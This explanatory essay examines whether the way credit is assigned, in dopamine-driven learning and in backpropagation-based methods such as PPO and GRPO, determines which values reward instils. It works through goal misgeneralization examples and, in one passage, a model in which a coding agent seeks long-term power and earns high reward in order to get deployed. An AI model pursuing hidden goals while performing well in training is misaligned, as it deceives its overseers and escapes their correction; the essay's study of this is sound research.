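# Does the way credit is assigned, in brains and in backpropagation, decide which values reward instils?

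## What does it mean to ask whether credit assignment shapes values?

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a single number, the reward, which arrives after the learner acts. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, write code or answer questions. Neuroscientists use much the same mathematics to describe how animals learn. In animals, food or warmth triggers a teaching signal in the brain, and dopamine is one of the main chemicals that carry it.

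A reward carries very little information, whether the learner is a brain or a network trained by backpropagation. Suppose a dog gets a biscuit for sitting on a mat while its owner holds a paper bag. Nothing about the biscuit shows which of these things earned it. Some process in the dog's brain, which researchers call credit assignment, has to turn the biscuit into changes in particular connections. Where those changes fall may determine whether the dog grows fond of sitting, the mat, the bag or the owner. The dispute is over whether how a learner assigns credit determines what it ends up wanting, or whether the same reward would produce the same wants under any procedure that works.

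### The terms

From here on, reward means only the signal that drives learning. A policy gives the probability that the learner will take each action in each situation. A value estimate is a learned prediction of future reward. In many artificial systems, a separate part called the critic makes these predictions and supplies the teaching signal for the actor, the part that chooses actions. Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* gives a simple explanation of why this helps. If the critic's estimate rises after an action, the action was probably good, and the learner can use that information without waiting for the final result. The prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner expected and what it then received, or newly expects.

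Unlike value estimates, values are acquired dispositions to steer towards or away from something. Textbooks often call value estimates "values", which invites confusion. To borrow an example from *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024), ordering an ice cream has a high value estimate because ice cream will follow, but few customers care about ordering for its own sake. An agent can also have values without value estimates. Some learning methods use no critic, so their agents have no value estimates, but those agents can still head for the same thing again and again.

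Aronowitz, a philosopher, goes further and argues that reward signals and value estimates together still miss part of what a person values. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist, but still plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?" Her old commitment still shapes how she divides up her options. Someone who doubts that this counts as a value can still accept that a disposition that steers behaviour may lie somewhere other than in a stored number.

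Demski defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into improvements of a strategy. The problem has a temporal half and a structural half. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the temporal half to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. A win or a loss comes after a long string of decisions, and the learner has to share out the credit among them. If a chess player loses at move 40 because of a blunder at move 12, temporal credit assignment traces the blame back to move 12. Structural credit assignment then spreads that blame over the parts of the network that produced the move, down to single connections. The survey leaves the structural half aside, but that half matters at least as much for values. The dog's mat and the owner's bag were both in view at the same instant, so even perfectly precise timing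 can't separate them.

### Why reward leaves the matter open

A learner could come to want anything that reliably went with reward in training. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a simple example, in which an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal that happens to be the only red object around. Training that favours reward then favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally. Either want would earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Philosophers call this underdetermination: the evidence fits several answers equally well.

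The same thing happens with much more capable learners. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay by Alex Mallen with Buck Shlegeris, considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a grade from another model. One agent might want the reward itself. Another might want long-term power and earn high reward because that gets it deployed. A third might have only narrow drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader. If all three are competent enough, they behave in the way that scores best. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that they behave differently only in situations that did not occur in training.

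When an agent's learned goal and the reward diverge, the result can be goal misgeneralization, in which the agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that only coincided with reward in training. The definition comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues. Their best-known agent was trained on game levels where a coin always lay at the end, and when the coin was moved, the agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. They distinguish this from a failure of skill, in which the agent acts incompetently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes another of their experiments, in which agents earned reward by opening boxes, and each box used up one key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so keys were scarce. When the experimenters reversed the proportions,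 the agents kept skilfully collecting keys, even though most of the keys no longer had a box to open.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit a set of spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow its partner. When the partner was replaced by one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed, and received large negative rewards that it could have avoided by standing still. The feedback was correct throughout. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, accordingly treats a badly specified goal and a badly generalized one as separate sources of risk, either of which is enough on its own.

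None of this yet implicates credit assignment. It shows that reward leaves a gap, and something has to fill it.

### Two cues and one reward

A very small learner makes the gap visible. It sees two cues, say a light and a tone, always together, and then receives a reward of 1. It keeps a weight for each cue and predicts reward by adding up the weights of whatever cues are present. After each trial it corrects itself by the delta rule:

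change in a cue's weight = that cue's learning rate × (reward received − reward predicted)

This is essentially the model of animal learning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In *RW1972*, Navarro writes the rate as the product of two numbers, one for the cue and one for the outcome, but a single number is enough here. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the same for both cues, so only their rates differ.

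Suppose one learner has rates of 0.25 for both cues, and another has 0.4 for the light and 0.1 for the tone. A third also has equal rates but has already seen the light without the tone, followed by reward, until the light's weight reached 1. Their weights change as follows (light first, tone second).

| Trials with both cues | Equal rates | Unequal rates | Light trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
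| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.6, 0.15 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.4375, 0.4375 | 0.7, 0.175 | 1, 0 |
| In the long run | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 0 |

Both cues share the same error, so their weights grow in proportion to their learning rates and stop growing when they add up to 1. If the light has been trained beforehand, no error remains, so the tone gains no weight. Psychologists call this blocking.

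All three learners end up predicting the reward perfectly. The first two also make the same predictions along the way (0, 0.5, 0.75, then 0.875). But when the tone is played alone, the three learners predict 0.5, 0.2 and 0 respectively. These are value estimates, not yet values, but they lead to different behaviour once the learners act on them. Given a choice between the tone and a certain reward of 0.3, the equal-rates learner chooses the tone and the other two choose the certain reward.

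Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, set out the general mathematics for weighted-sum learners like this one. When there are more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights fit perfectly. In the example, these settings form a line of all the pairs that add up to 1. Gradient descent, which is the same as the delta rule with equal rates, ends at the point on that line closest to where it started. From (0, 0), that point is (0.5, 0.5). A learner that starts at (1, 0) is already on the line, so its weights don't change. Unequal rates have the same effect as counting a step along the tone's axis as longer, which makes (0.8, 0.2) the closest point to (0, 0).

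So the starting state and the rule both affect the result, but not every detail of the rule does. Gunasekar and colleagues show that step size doesn't change where plain gradient descent ends up, provided the process settles on a perfect fit. It can change the end point of natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to the current weights, even with two weights and a single training example. Large neural networks are much more complicated than either case, and nobody has a comparable formula for where they end up.

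### Three possible answers

One answer is that the credit-assignment rule matters because it gives some reward-correlated features more credit than others, and the learner comes to care about the favoured ones. On this view, a different rule would favour different features and so instil different values. Turner leans this way in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He expects the training set-up to substantially affect which values develop, but allows that some algorithm might reliably produce agents that want reward itself.

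The opposite answer is that only the reward matters. It rests on convergence theorems, which prove that under stated conditions a learning algorithm reaches the best policy for its reward function wherever it started. The example of the tone and the light does not refute this, because all three learners did converge and they differ only in a situation that never came up in training. Someone who holds this view can reply that a learner will eventually meet nearly every situation if its life is long enough or its training broad enough.

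A third answer, between these two, is that the rule matters only while training is incomplete or narrow. If the example also included trials in which the tone sounds alone and no reward follows, only one pair of weights would fit every trial, 1 for the light and 0 for the tone. All three learners would eventually reach those weights, whatever their rates. But if training stopped after a handful of the new trials, the earlier differences between the learners would remain.

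How soon such differences fade in a real network is an empirical question. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), how fast a network loses the influence of its starting state depends on the number of updates, the learning rate, the batch size and any explicit weight decay, rather than on the number of passes through the data. Mallen thinks language models are still well short of the end point. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* estimates that many of them finish reinforcement learning without ever having tried certain tricks that training would have rewarded, and so stay closer to what they were before it began.

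### The rule and its neighbours

Brains and artificial networks use different learning rules, and people and language models plainly want different things, insofar as language models want anything. The first difference need not explain the second, because brains and language models also differ in architecture, training data, rewards and starting state. A newborn starts with what evolution gave it, whereas a language model about to begin reinforcement learning has already absorbed a large part of the internet. Any of these differences could account for the difference in wants. The same problem arises in the example of the tone and the light. The learner with the pretrained light had the same rule as the equal-rates learner, but it ended at (1, 0) because of its different history, which is not part of credit assignment. The unequal rates are ambiguous too, since in an animal they might reflect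 a bright light and a faint tone, and so depend on the senses as much as on the learning rule.

A clean test would change only the credit-assignment rule. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to this. They trained the same small network, from the same starting weights, with three different optimizers, which are procedures for turning gradients into weight changes. Each time, the network learned three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Shampoo is an optimizer that takes account of how changes in one weight affect the gradient on another. With Shampoo, the network forgot less of the earlier tasks and its internal representation used fewer dimensions than with the more common SGD and AdamW. Pascanu and colleagues describe this in terms of credit: a different optimizer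 changes which parts of the error are attributed to which weights.

That is decent evidence that the rule can alter what a network learns, on a very small scale. It is weak evidence about values, because the experiment measured forgetting rather than wanting. All three optimizers also start from backpropagation's gradients, so the experiment compares closely related rules rather than a brain's rule with a machine's. Work on prediction tasks is a little closer to the case of the tone and the light. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that in financial forecasting, the optimizer determined which of many nearly optimal functions the network learned, even where the errors on test data were statistically indistinguishable. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) draws attention to which inputs the learned function relies on, and cites earlier studies in which an easily learned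 cue crowded out more reliable ones.

### What would show that a learner has a value

To find out which values a learner has acquired, an experimenter has to separate features that occurred together in training and see what the learner chooses. The test might present a tone without the light, keys without boxes, or a partner who leads the wrong way. Good performance in training isn't enough evidence, because every candidate value predicts it, and a difference in weights doesn't count if it never affects behaviour. The learner has to remain competent in the new situation, or its choice may only reflect confusion. The experimenter also has to prevent further learning during the test, or at least look at the first few choices, because otherwise the test becomes more training.

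Turner's definition of a reward optimizer is a test of this kind. A reward optimizer is an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For instance, it would choose the reward signal that normally follows pizza, without the pizza, over pizza that triggers no reward signal. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward.

Each such test separates only the features it was built to separate. The key-collecting agents' behaviour showed that they wanted more than to open boxes, but a room with only keys and boxes cannot show whether they wanted keys or would have collected any small object in their path.

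## How does the brain decide which synapses a reward changes?

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another, and brains learn largely by making synapses stronger or weaker. When the dog gets its biscuit, an enormous number of its synapses could change, but only some do. The usual explanation is that a burst of dopamine spreads over a wide area and sets how much learning happens and in which direction, while a short-lived chemical mark at each synapse determines whether that synapse takes part.

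### The broadcast signal

The standard account of the dopamine burst comes from temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s. The learner divides its experience into successive states and keeps a value estimate, V, for each one. When it moves from a state s to the next state s′, it computes a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

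Here r is the reward received at that step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds δ, multiplied by a learning rate, to V(s). The delta rule in the light-and-tone example compared a prediction only with the reward at the end of the trial. TD learning also compares each prediction with the next one, so it can learn before any reward arrives. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) explains that a sudden rise in the value estimate means the states leading up to it were undervalued. If the dog hears the biscuit tin open, δ is positive even though the dog has eaten nothing, and whatever came just before the sound gains credit.

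*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that many dopamine neurons in monkeys fire much as this equation predicts. In one task, a monkey received a drop of juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

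The equation gives the same three results if the juice counts as a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and the trained monkey's value estimate after the light is 1. The light comes without warning, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The juice then arrives as predicted, so δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) describes a more demanding test. In a task with several steps and several future rewards, the size of the dopamine response closely followed the TD error from step to step.

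Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons that Schultz and colleagues recorded responded in these ways. The bursts did not differ between a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. In their model, dopamine neurons combine input from many brain regions into a single number and send it to wide areas of the brain at once. That number has a size and a sign, but it carries no information about which sight or movement led to the reward.

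The dopamine signal can affect which cue gets credit. Animals normally learn little about a cue that is added to one already predicting the reward. This effect, called blocking, is usually explained by the lack of a prediction error when the reward is expected, so supplying the error artificially should prevent it. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe how Steinberg and colleagues tested this in rats with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light from an implanted fibre. When the experimenters triggered a dopamine burst at the moment the error would normally have been missing, the rats did learn about the added cue. This is some of the most direct evidence that the teaching signal, and not just a reward's presence, controls what an animal learns from the reward.

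### The mark at the synapse

A signal that reaches many synapses at once needs something local to make it selective. In a three-factor rule, that something is the eligibility trace. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, set out the general form. Leaving out some constants, it comes to two lines:

change in trace = input activity × output activity − decay

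change in synaptic strength = trace × broadcast signal

In the first line, a synapse is marked only when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. If the sight of the bag sends signals to two neurons but only one of them fires, only the synapse onto that one is marked. The mark alone doesn't change the synapse, and it soon fades. If dopamine rises while the mark lasts, the synapse strengthens, and if dopamine dips, it weakens. Unmarked synapses don't change, however large the dopamine burst.

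An example shows what the trace adds to TD learning. A learner passes through three states in a row and then receives a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.1, γ is 1, and every value estimate starts at 0. On the first trial, moving from one state to the next produces no error, because all the estimates are 0. The only error comes at the end, where δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Without a trace (a method called TD(0)), only the last state's estimate changes, by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

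Now each state gets a mark of 1 when the learner visits it, and the mark is multiplied by λ = 0.9 at each later step. When the reward arrives, the marks on the first, middle and last states are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so their estimates rise by 0.081, 0.09 and 0.1. The next trials go as follows (first state, middle state, last state).

| Trials | No trace | Trace with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.081, 0.09, 0.1 |
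| 2 | 0, 0.01, 0.19 | 0.156, 0.172, 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.001, 0.028, 0.271 | 0.225, 0.247, 0.271 |
| In the long run | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last state's estimate is the same in both columns throughout. After three trials, the first state's estimate is more than 200 times larger with the trace than without it, but both learners eventually reach the same estimates because every state in the chain leads to the reward. In this example, the choice of rule matters only while training is incomplete.

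However, the trace gives credit to any recent activity, whether or not it helped. Gerstner and colleagues illustrate this with a baby who grasps at a bottle three times and succeeds only on the third. A trace that lasts much less than a second has gone by the time the milk arrives, so the baby learns nothing. If it lasts much longer than a second, the two failed grasps are reinforced almost as much as the successful one. They conclude that a trace for learning simple actions ought to last between about 0.2 and 2 seconds.

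### How long the mark lasts

Theorists relied on eligibility traces for decades before anyone had much data on how long they last at real synapses. The best-known measurement comes from *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines* (Yagishita et al., 2014), which studied neurons in the nucleus accumbens, part of a deep brain region called the striatum. A dendritic spine is a tiny bulge on a neuron that receives input from a synapse, and it grows when the synapse strengthens.

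In the experiment Gerstner and colleagues describe, the experimenters released glutamate, the usual excitatory transmitter, at a single spine and immediately made the receiving neuron fire three times. They repeated this ten times over about one second. They also stimulated dopamine fibres for 0.3 seconds at various moments before, during or after that second. After 15 rounds they measured the spine.

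The spine grew most when the dopamine began 0.6 seconds after the start of the pairing. It still grew when dopamine came one second after the pairing ended, but not when dopamine came four seconds after the end or one second before the start. Yagishita and colleagues put the window at 0.3 to 2 seconds after the start. They attributed this narrow window to the neuron's thin outer branches, where the enzyme protein kinase A became active only if dopamine arrived in time. In *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning*, Shindou and colleagues found a similar delayed effect of dopamine using a different method, electrical recording from whole neurons in the mouse striatum.

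Those experiments used slices of tissue, and the experimenters supplied all three factors themselves. Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues (2022), in *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*, looked for the same window in living mice. They played a half-second tone and delivered a drop of sweetened water at a fixed time relative to it. After 180 pairings, mice had learned to lick in anticipation of the water if it came at the start of the tone, or half a second or one second later, but not if it came two seconds later or before the tone. The researchers found the same window when they replaced the tone with direct stimulation of the fibres that run from the amygdala to the accumbens, so the limit probably doesn't come from the mouse's hearing. Each group had only 5 to 11 mice, so the exact edge of the window is uncertain.

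Animals can learn from rewards that come much later than that. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that animals can learn approach behaviour despite delays of 10 to 60 seconds. TD learning is one possible explanation. Once a cue has a value estimate, it triggers its own prediction error, which can train whatever came a second earlier. Animals may also hold an event in working memory, and some synapses outside the striatum keep their marks for longer, about ten minutes in the hippocampus. Taste aversions can form over delays of hours.

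Even a well-timed reward can credit more than the cue that preceded it. Iino and colleagues (2020) found in *Dopamine D2 receptors in discrimination learning and spine enlargement* that mice rewarded after one tone at first responded to other tones as well. Presumably similar tones excite many of the same inputs to the striatum, so the synapses marked by one tone overlap with those marked by the others. With further training, the mice learned to tell the tones apart, and this depended on a dip in dopamine when an expected reward didn't come.

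### What the cortex supplies

Dopamine doesn't reach all parts of the brain equally. Dopamine neurons project densely to the striatum, which helps select actions. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) also lists the frontal cortex among the main targets, but much of the rest of the cortex receives only sparse projections.

The striatum gets its input from the cortex, the hippocampus and the amygdala, and much of that input is already highly processed. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023), an unexpected reward raises dopamine in the striatum, which strengthens the inputs that were active just before. So the dog's synapses that compete for credit may already correspond to something like "paper bag" or "owner". The dog would have acquired those concepts earlier, perhaps by learning to predict what it will see and hear next. Researchers dispute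 whether the cortex does this with anything like backpropagation.

If that is right, reward mainly trains judgements about concepts, and another kind of learning forms the concepts. The dog's history therefore limits what it can come to want. A puppy that cannot yet tell its owner from other people can't grow fond of the owner in particular, however precisely the timing of a biscuit determines which synapses change. Two animals with the same learning rule and the same rewards could acquire different values because their cortices had formed different concepts.

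Some evidence supports this division of labour. Yamaguchi and colleagues blocked an enzyme that synapses need in order to strengthen. Blocking it in the accumbens prevented mice from learning that the tone predicted water, but mice learned normally when it was blocked in the prefrontal cortex. However, this task was unusually simple, and mice pick it up within an hour. Tasks in which a mouse has to lick to get the water take several days to learn and do involve the prefrontal cortex.

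Synapses in the cortex can follow their own three-factor rules, with different chemicals as the third factor. Gerstner and colleagues describe experiments by He and colleagues on slices of cortex, in which noradrenaline strengthened synapses that carried one kind of recent mark and serotonin weakened synapses that carried another. Dopamine had no effect in the visual cortex, but it promoted strengthening in the frontal cortex. Noradrenaline often accompanies surprise, which would suit a cortex that learns mainly by prediction. However, He and colleagues suspected a link to reward, because animals trained with rewards get better at telling similar sights apart. At most, the evidence supports the view that reward shapes judgements more than concepts.

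### Does dopamine really carry a TD error?

Dudhabhate and Costa think the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but that researchers may soon have to heavily revise or abandon the temporal-difference (TD) account. Dopamine neurons differ according to where they project, and the resemblance is clearest in the pathway to the accumbens. Even there, dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the simple TD account doesn't predict. Dopamine neurons can also respond when one reward replaces another of similar value. TD theorists can explain the steady climb by assuming that value estimates rise more and more steeply near the goal, and several groups have proposed that different neurons carry errors for different value estimates.

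Other researchers have proposed replacing the TD error with something else, and the choice affects which events and actions get credit.

#### Looking back for causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that animals learn by working backwards from reward, whereas a TD learner predicts what will follow a cue. They propose that an animal that has just received something important searches its memory for whatever comes before it more often than chance would explain, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. They call the algorithm ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations".

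The two accounts often predict the same thing, so Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests where their predictions should differ, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In the first, mice with no experience of the laboratory received drops of sugar water at random moments, about one every 12 seconds. The dopamine response grew with experience in every animal, whereas a TD error should be largest at the start, when the drops are most surprising, and then fall slightly.

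In another test, experimenters trained mice on a sequence in which one cue led to a second cue, which led to sugar water. They suppressed the mice's dopamine neurons from the second cue until the drink arrived. TD learning passes credit back one step at a time, so the first cue should have received none. All the mice learned anyway, and dopamine came to respond to the first cue. If Jeong and colleagues are right, an early event can get credit without an unbroken chain of prediction errors leading back to it.

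In their account, credit also depends on how common rewards are. In a further test, every cue still led to a reward, but the experimenters also gave rewards without any cue. The dopamine response to the cue declined faster than it did when they stopped giving rewards altogether. By the same logic, a dog that also gets biscuits elsewhere in the house should lose interest in the mat, even if sitting on it always earns a biscuit.

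*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) quantifies this idea. Across many conditions in mice, the amount learned from each pairing was proportional to the time between rewards. Mice rewarded every five minutes should therefore learn ten times as much per reward as mice rewarded every 30 seconds, and both groups should learn the same amount in an hour. Under most TD models, the mice rewarded more often would learn much more in that hour. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), one reason spacing would matter in ANCCR is that the memory trace lasts longer when rewards are further apart, so earlier events can get credit. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues reached a related conclusion without ANCCR in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024). They found that learning depends on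 how much a cue reduces uncertainty about when the reward will come, not simply on how often the two occur together.

Researchers still disagree about whether the brain learns by predicting forward from cues or by looking back from rewards. Qian and colleagues weakened the link between a cue and its reward by adding extra rewards, some without warning and some after a different cue. Both kinds lower the proportion of rewards that follow the original cue, so a simple backward-looking learner should respond to both in the same way. The unannounced rewards weakened the link more, which fits forward prediction better, because they make reward likely even when there is no cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that animals may group together cues that lead to the same reward. An extra reward after any cue would then partly protect the original association.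 Jeong and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every version of TD learning, since theorists can choose how an animal divides time into states, though this freedom is as much a weakness of the theory as a protection.

#### Setting the pace of learning

In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) propose that dopamine controls how fast an animal learns, while another signal sets the direction of learning. They gave thirsty mice sweetened water one second after a tone ended, and tracked how the mice got quicker at collecting it. The mice improved partly by preparing during the wait and partly by reacting faster when the water arrived.

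In their model, the error that directs learning is the difference between how quickly the mouse collected the water and how quickly it was expected to. The dopamine-like signal only scales the update. The model learned significantly worse when that signal carried the error instead. Real mice with larger dopamine responses to reward in the first 100 trials were slower to collect the water at the end of training (a correlation of 0.81 across nine animals), and the model reproduced this pattern. Coddington and colleagues also report that artificially changing dopamine had several effects that learning from value estimates could not explain.

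On the TD account, a burst of dopamine strengthens whatever the animal just did. If Coddington and colleagues are right, a burst after an unusually clumsy attempt would instead make the animal abandon that attempt sooner, because the performance error would be negative and dopamine would magnify it. However, their account rests on one fairly narrow task, and a model that learns well with dopamine in a given role doesn't establish that dopamine has that role in the brain.

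#### Credit for repetition

Some dopamine signals seem to contain no information about reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. They recorded dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, and in the tail of the striatum, at the rear.

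In the ventral striatum, dopamine behaved much like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the other side, and barely responded to the outcome. This response to movement shrank as the mouse learned the task. It was smaller if the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound, and larger if an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual sound. A reward bigger or smaller than expected made no significant difference. Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the signal as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and the action it was likely to take in that situation.

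The signal also affects behaviour. Destroying the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum slowed learning. Triggering dopamine release there at the time of the action biased the mice's choices, but triggering it at the time of the outcome did not.

If this is right, an action gets credit just because the animal performed it. Greenstreet and colleagues' modelling suggests that such a system can't identify which action leads to reward, so the reward-based system has to find that action first, and repetition then strengthens it. A mouse that keeps turning left may therefore do so because it wants the water, or just because it has turned left hundreds of times. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to make the water worthless to the mouse and see whether it keeps turning left.

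#### Surprise without reward

Dopamine may respond to surprises that have nothing to do with reward. *Dopamine in the Nucleus Accumbens Signals Salience of Auditory Deviance* (Iizuka, Yamaki and Shiramatsu, 2026) found that dopamine signals breaks in a regular pattern of sounds even when no reward is at stake. A related proposal, from *The phantastic organ* (2026), is that dopamine reflects how confident an animal is in its current plan. An unexpected reward would usually raise that confidence, so the dopamine response often looks like a prediction error, but useful information with no reward attached should raise it too. On either account, dopamine could allow learning when the animal has received no reward.

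Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, tested such a case in rats using sensory preconditioning. In this procedure, an animal first learns, without reward, that one neutral cue predicts another. Only the second cue is then followed by reward. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues during the first stage and errors in predicting reward during the second. In the final test, dopamine in the accumbens reflected the worth that the rats could infer for a cue from the two stages. The first cue had never come before a reward, so no eligibility trace from it could have remained when the reward arrived. It could gain worth only through what the rats had already learned about the link between the cues.

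## How does backpropagation assign credit, and how different is the brain?

Engineers can use backpropagation to compute exactly how a small change to any one connection in an artificial network would have changed the network's output. No experimenter can do this with a brain. When a network is trained on reward, the policy gradient turns rewards into changes in how likely each action is, and backpropagation computes which weights to change to produce them.

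### From reward to a change in probability

Take a policy that chooses among a few actions, each with its own reward:

expected reward = sum over actions of (probability × reward)

Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the rewards. So the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight, is:

gradient of expected reward = sum over actions of (gradient of probability × reward)

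To work out this sum directly, a learner would have to try every action. A standard identity from calculus gets round that. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so:

gradient of expected reward = sum over actions of (probability × reward × gradient of log probability)

A sum weighted by probabilities is an average over the actions the policy takes. The learner can therefore act, multiply the reward by the gradient of the log probability of the action it took, and change its weights by a small multiple of the result. This procedure is called REINFORCE, and it is the simplest policy-gradient method. Any single estimate of the gradient may be far off, but the estimates average out to the true gradient.

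The weakness of REINFORCE is that its updates are noisy. Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose A, which gives a reward of 11, or B, which gives 10. When it chooses A, REINFORCE raises its preference for A by 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. When it chooses B, REINFORCE lowers that preference by 0.5 × 10 = 5. The average update is 0.25 in favour of A, which is the right direction, but it is so small compared with the individual updates that the policy needs many trials to learn reliably that A is better.

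Subtracting a baseline from the reward fixes this. With a baseline of 10.5, choosing A moves the preference towards A by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Choosing B earns 0.5 less than the baseline, so it also moves the preference towards A by 0.25. The noise is gone because both choices now give the same update, and the average update hasn't changed. A baseline never changes the average as long as it doesn't depend on the action chosen. This is because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and multiplying them by a constant still gives 0. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

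### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, gets its baseline from a critic. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, give the usual formula for the advantage of an action at time t:

advantage = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

Each δ is the TD error that many neuroscientists think dopamine signals. An action gets credit for the TD errors that follow it, and the credit shrinks with each step, much as an eligibility trace decays. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, an error 50 steps after the action gets about 8 per cent of full weight.

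PPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch of experience. It compares each action's new probability with its old one, and once the ratio has changed by more than a set limit, often 20 per cent, in the direction the advantage favours, that action stops contributing to the update. An action's own reward can raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.6 in one round, but from 0.001 to only 0.0012. Rare behaviour therefore becomes common slowly, even if it earns a high reward.

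Training a good critic for a language model is hard. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't use one. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct answers then have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The original version also divides by the spread of rewards within the group.

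### The same credit for every token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) explains that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A correct answer may contain one clever step, several routine ones and a mistake that the model later corrected, and the tokens in all of them get an advantage of +0.75.

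The tokens don't all change equally, though. The push on a token's score is the advantage times one minus the token's probability, so a token with a 99 per cent probability gets a fiftieth of the push of one with a 50 per cent probability. Uniform credit is also less misleading than it looks, because if a flattering phrase turns up equally often in good and bad answers to the same question, its positive and negative credit cancel over time. But if it turns up more often in good answers, it gains credit overall, whether or not it helped.

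That cancelling takes a lot of data when answers are long. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, finds that with a single reward at the end, treating the answer as one action or as many gives the same estimate. The variance, or noise, of that estimate has a term for each token and another for each pair of tokens, so in the worst case it grows with the square of the length. An answer of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs. According to Zhang, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on hard competition mathematics, and agents in one software-repair setup averaged about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns. With only a final reward, a bad decision on turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of sound ones after it. Zhang cites one study in which agents trained this way fell into safe, repetitive behaviour.

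### Attempts at finer credit

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026, 56 of which propose a new way of assigning credit. Some of these methods test parts of an answer by experiment. VinePPO has the model write several continuations from a point inside its answer and uses the share that succeed to estimate that point's value. If 3 in 10 succeed from one point and 8 in 10 from a later one, the text in between probably helped. SPRO removes a step and measures how much the chance of a correct answer drops. Its reported training efficiency is 3.4 times that of GRPO.

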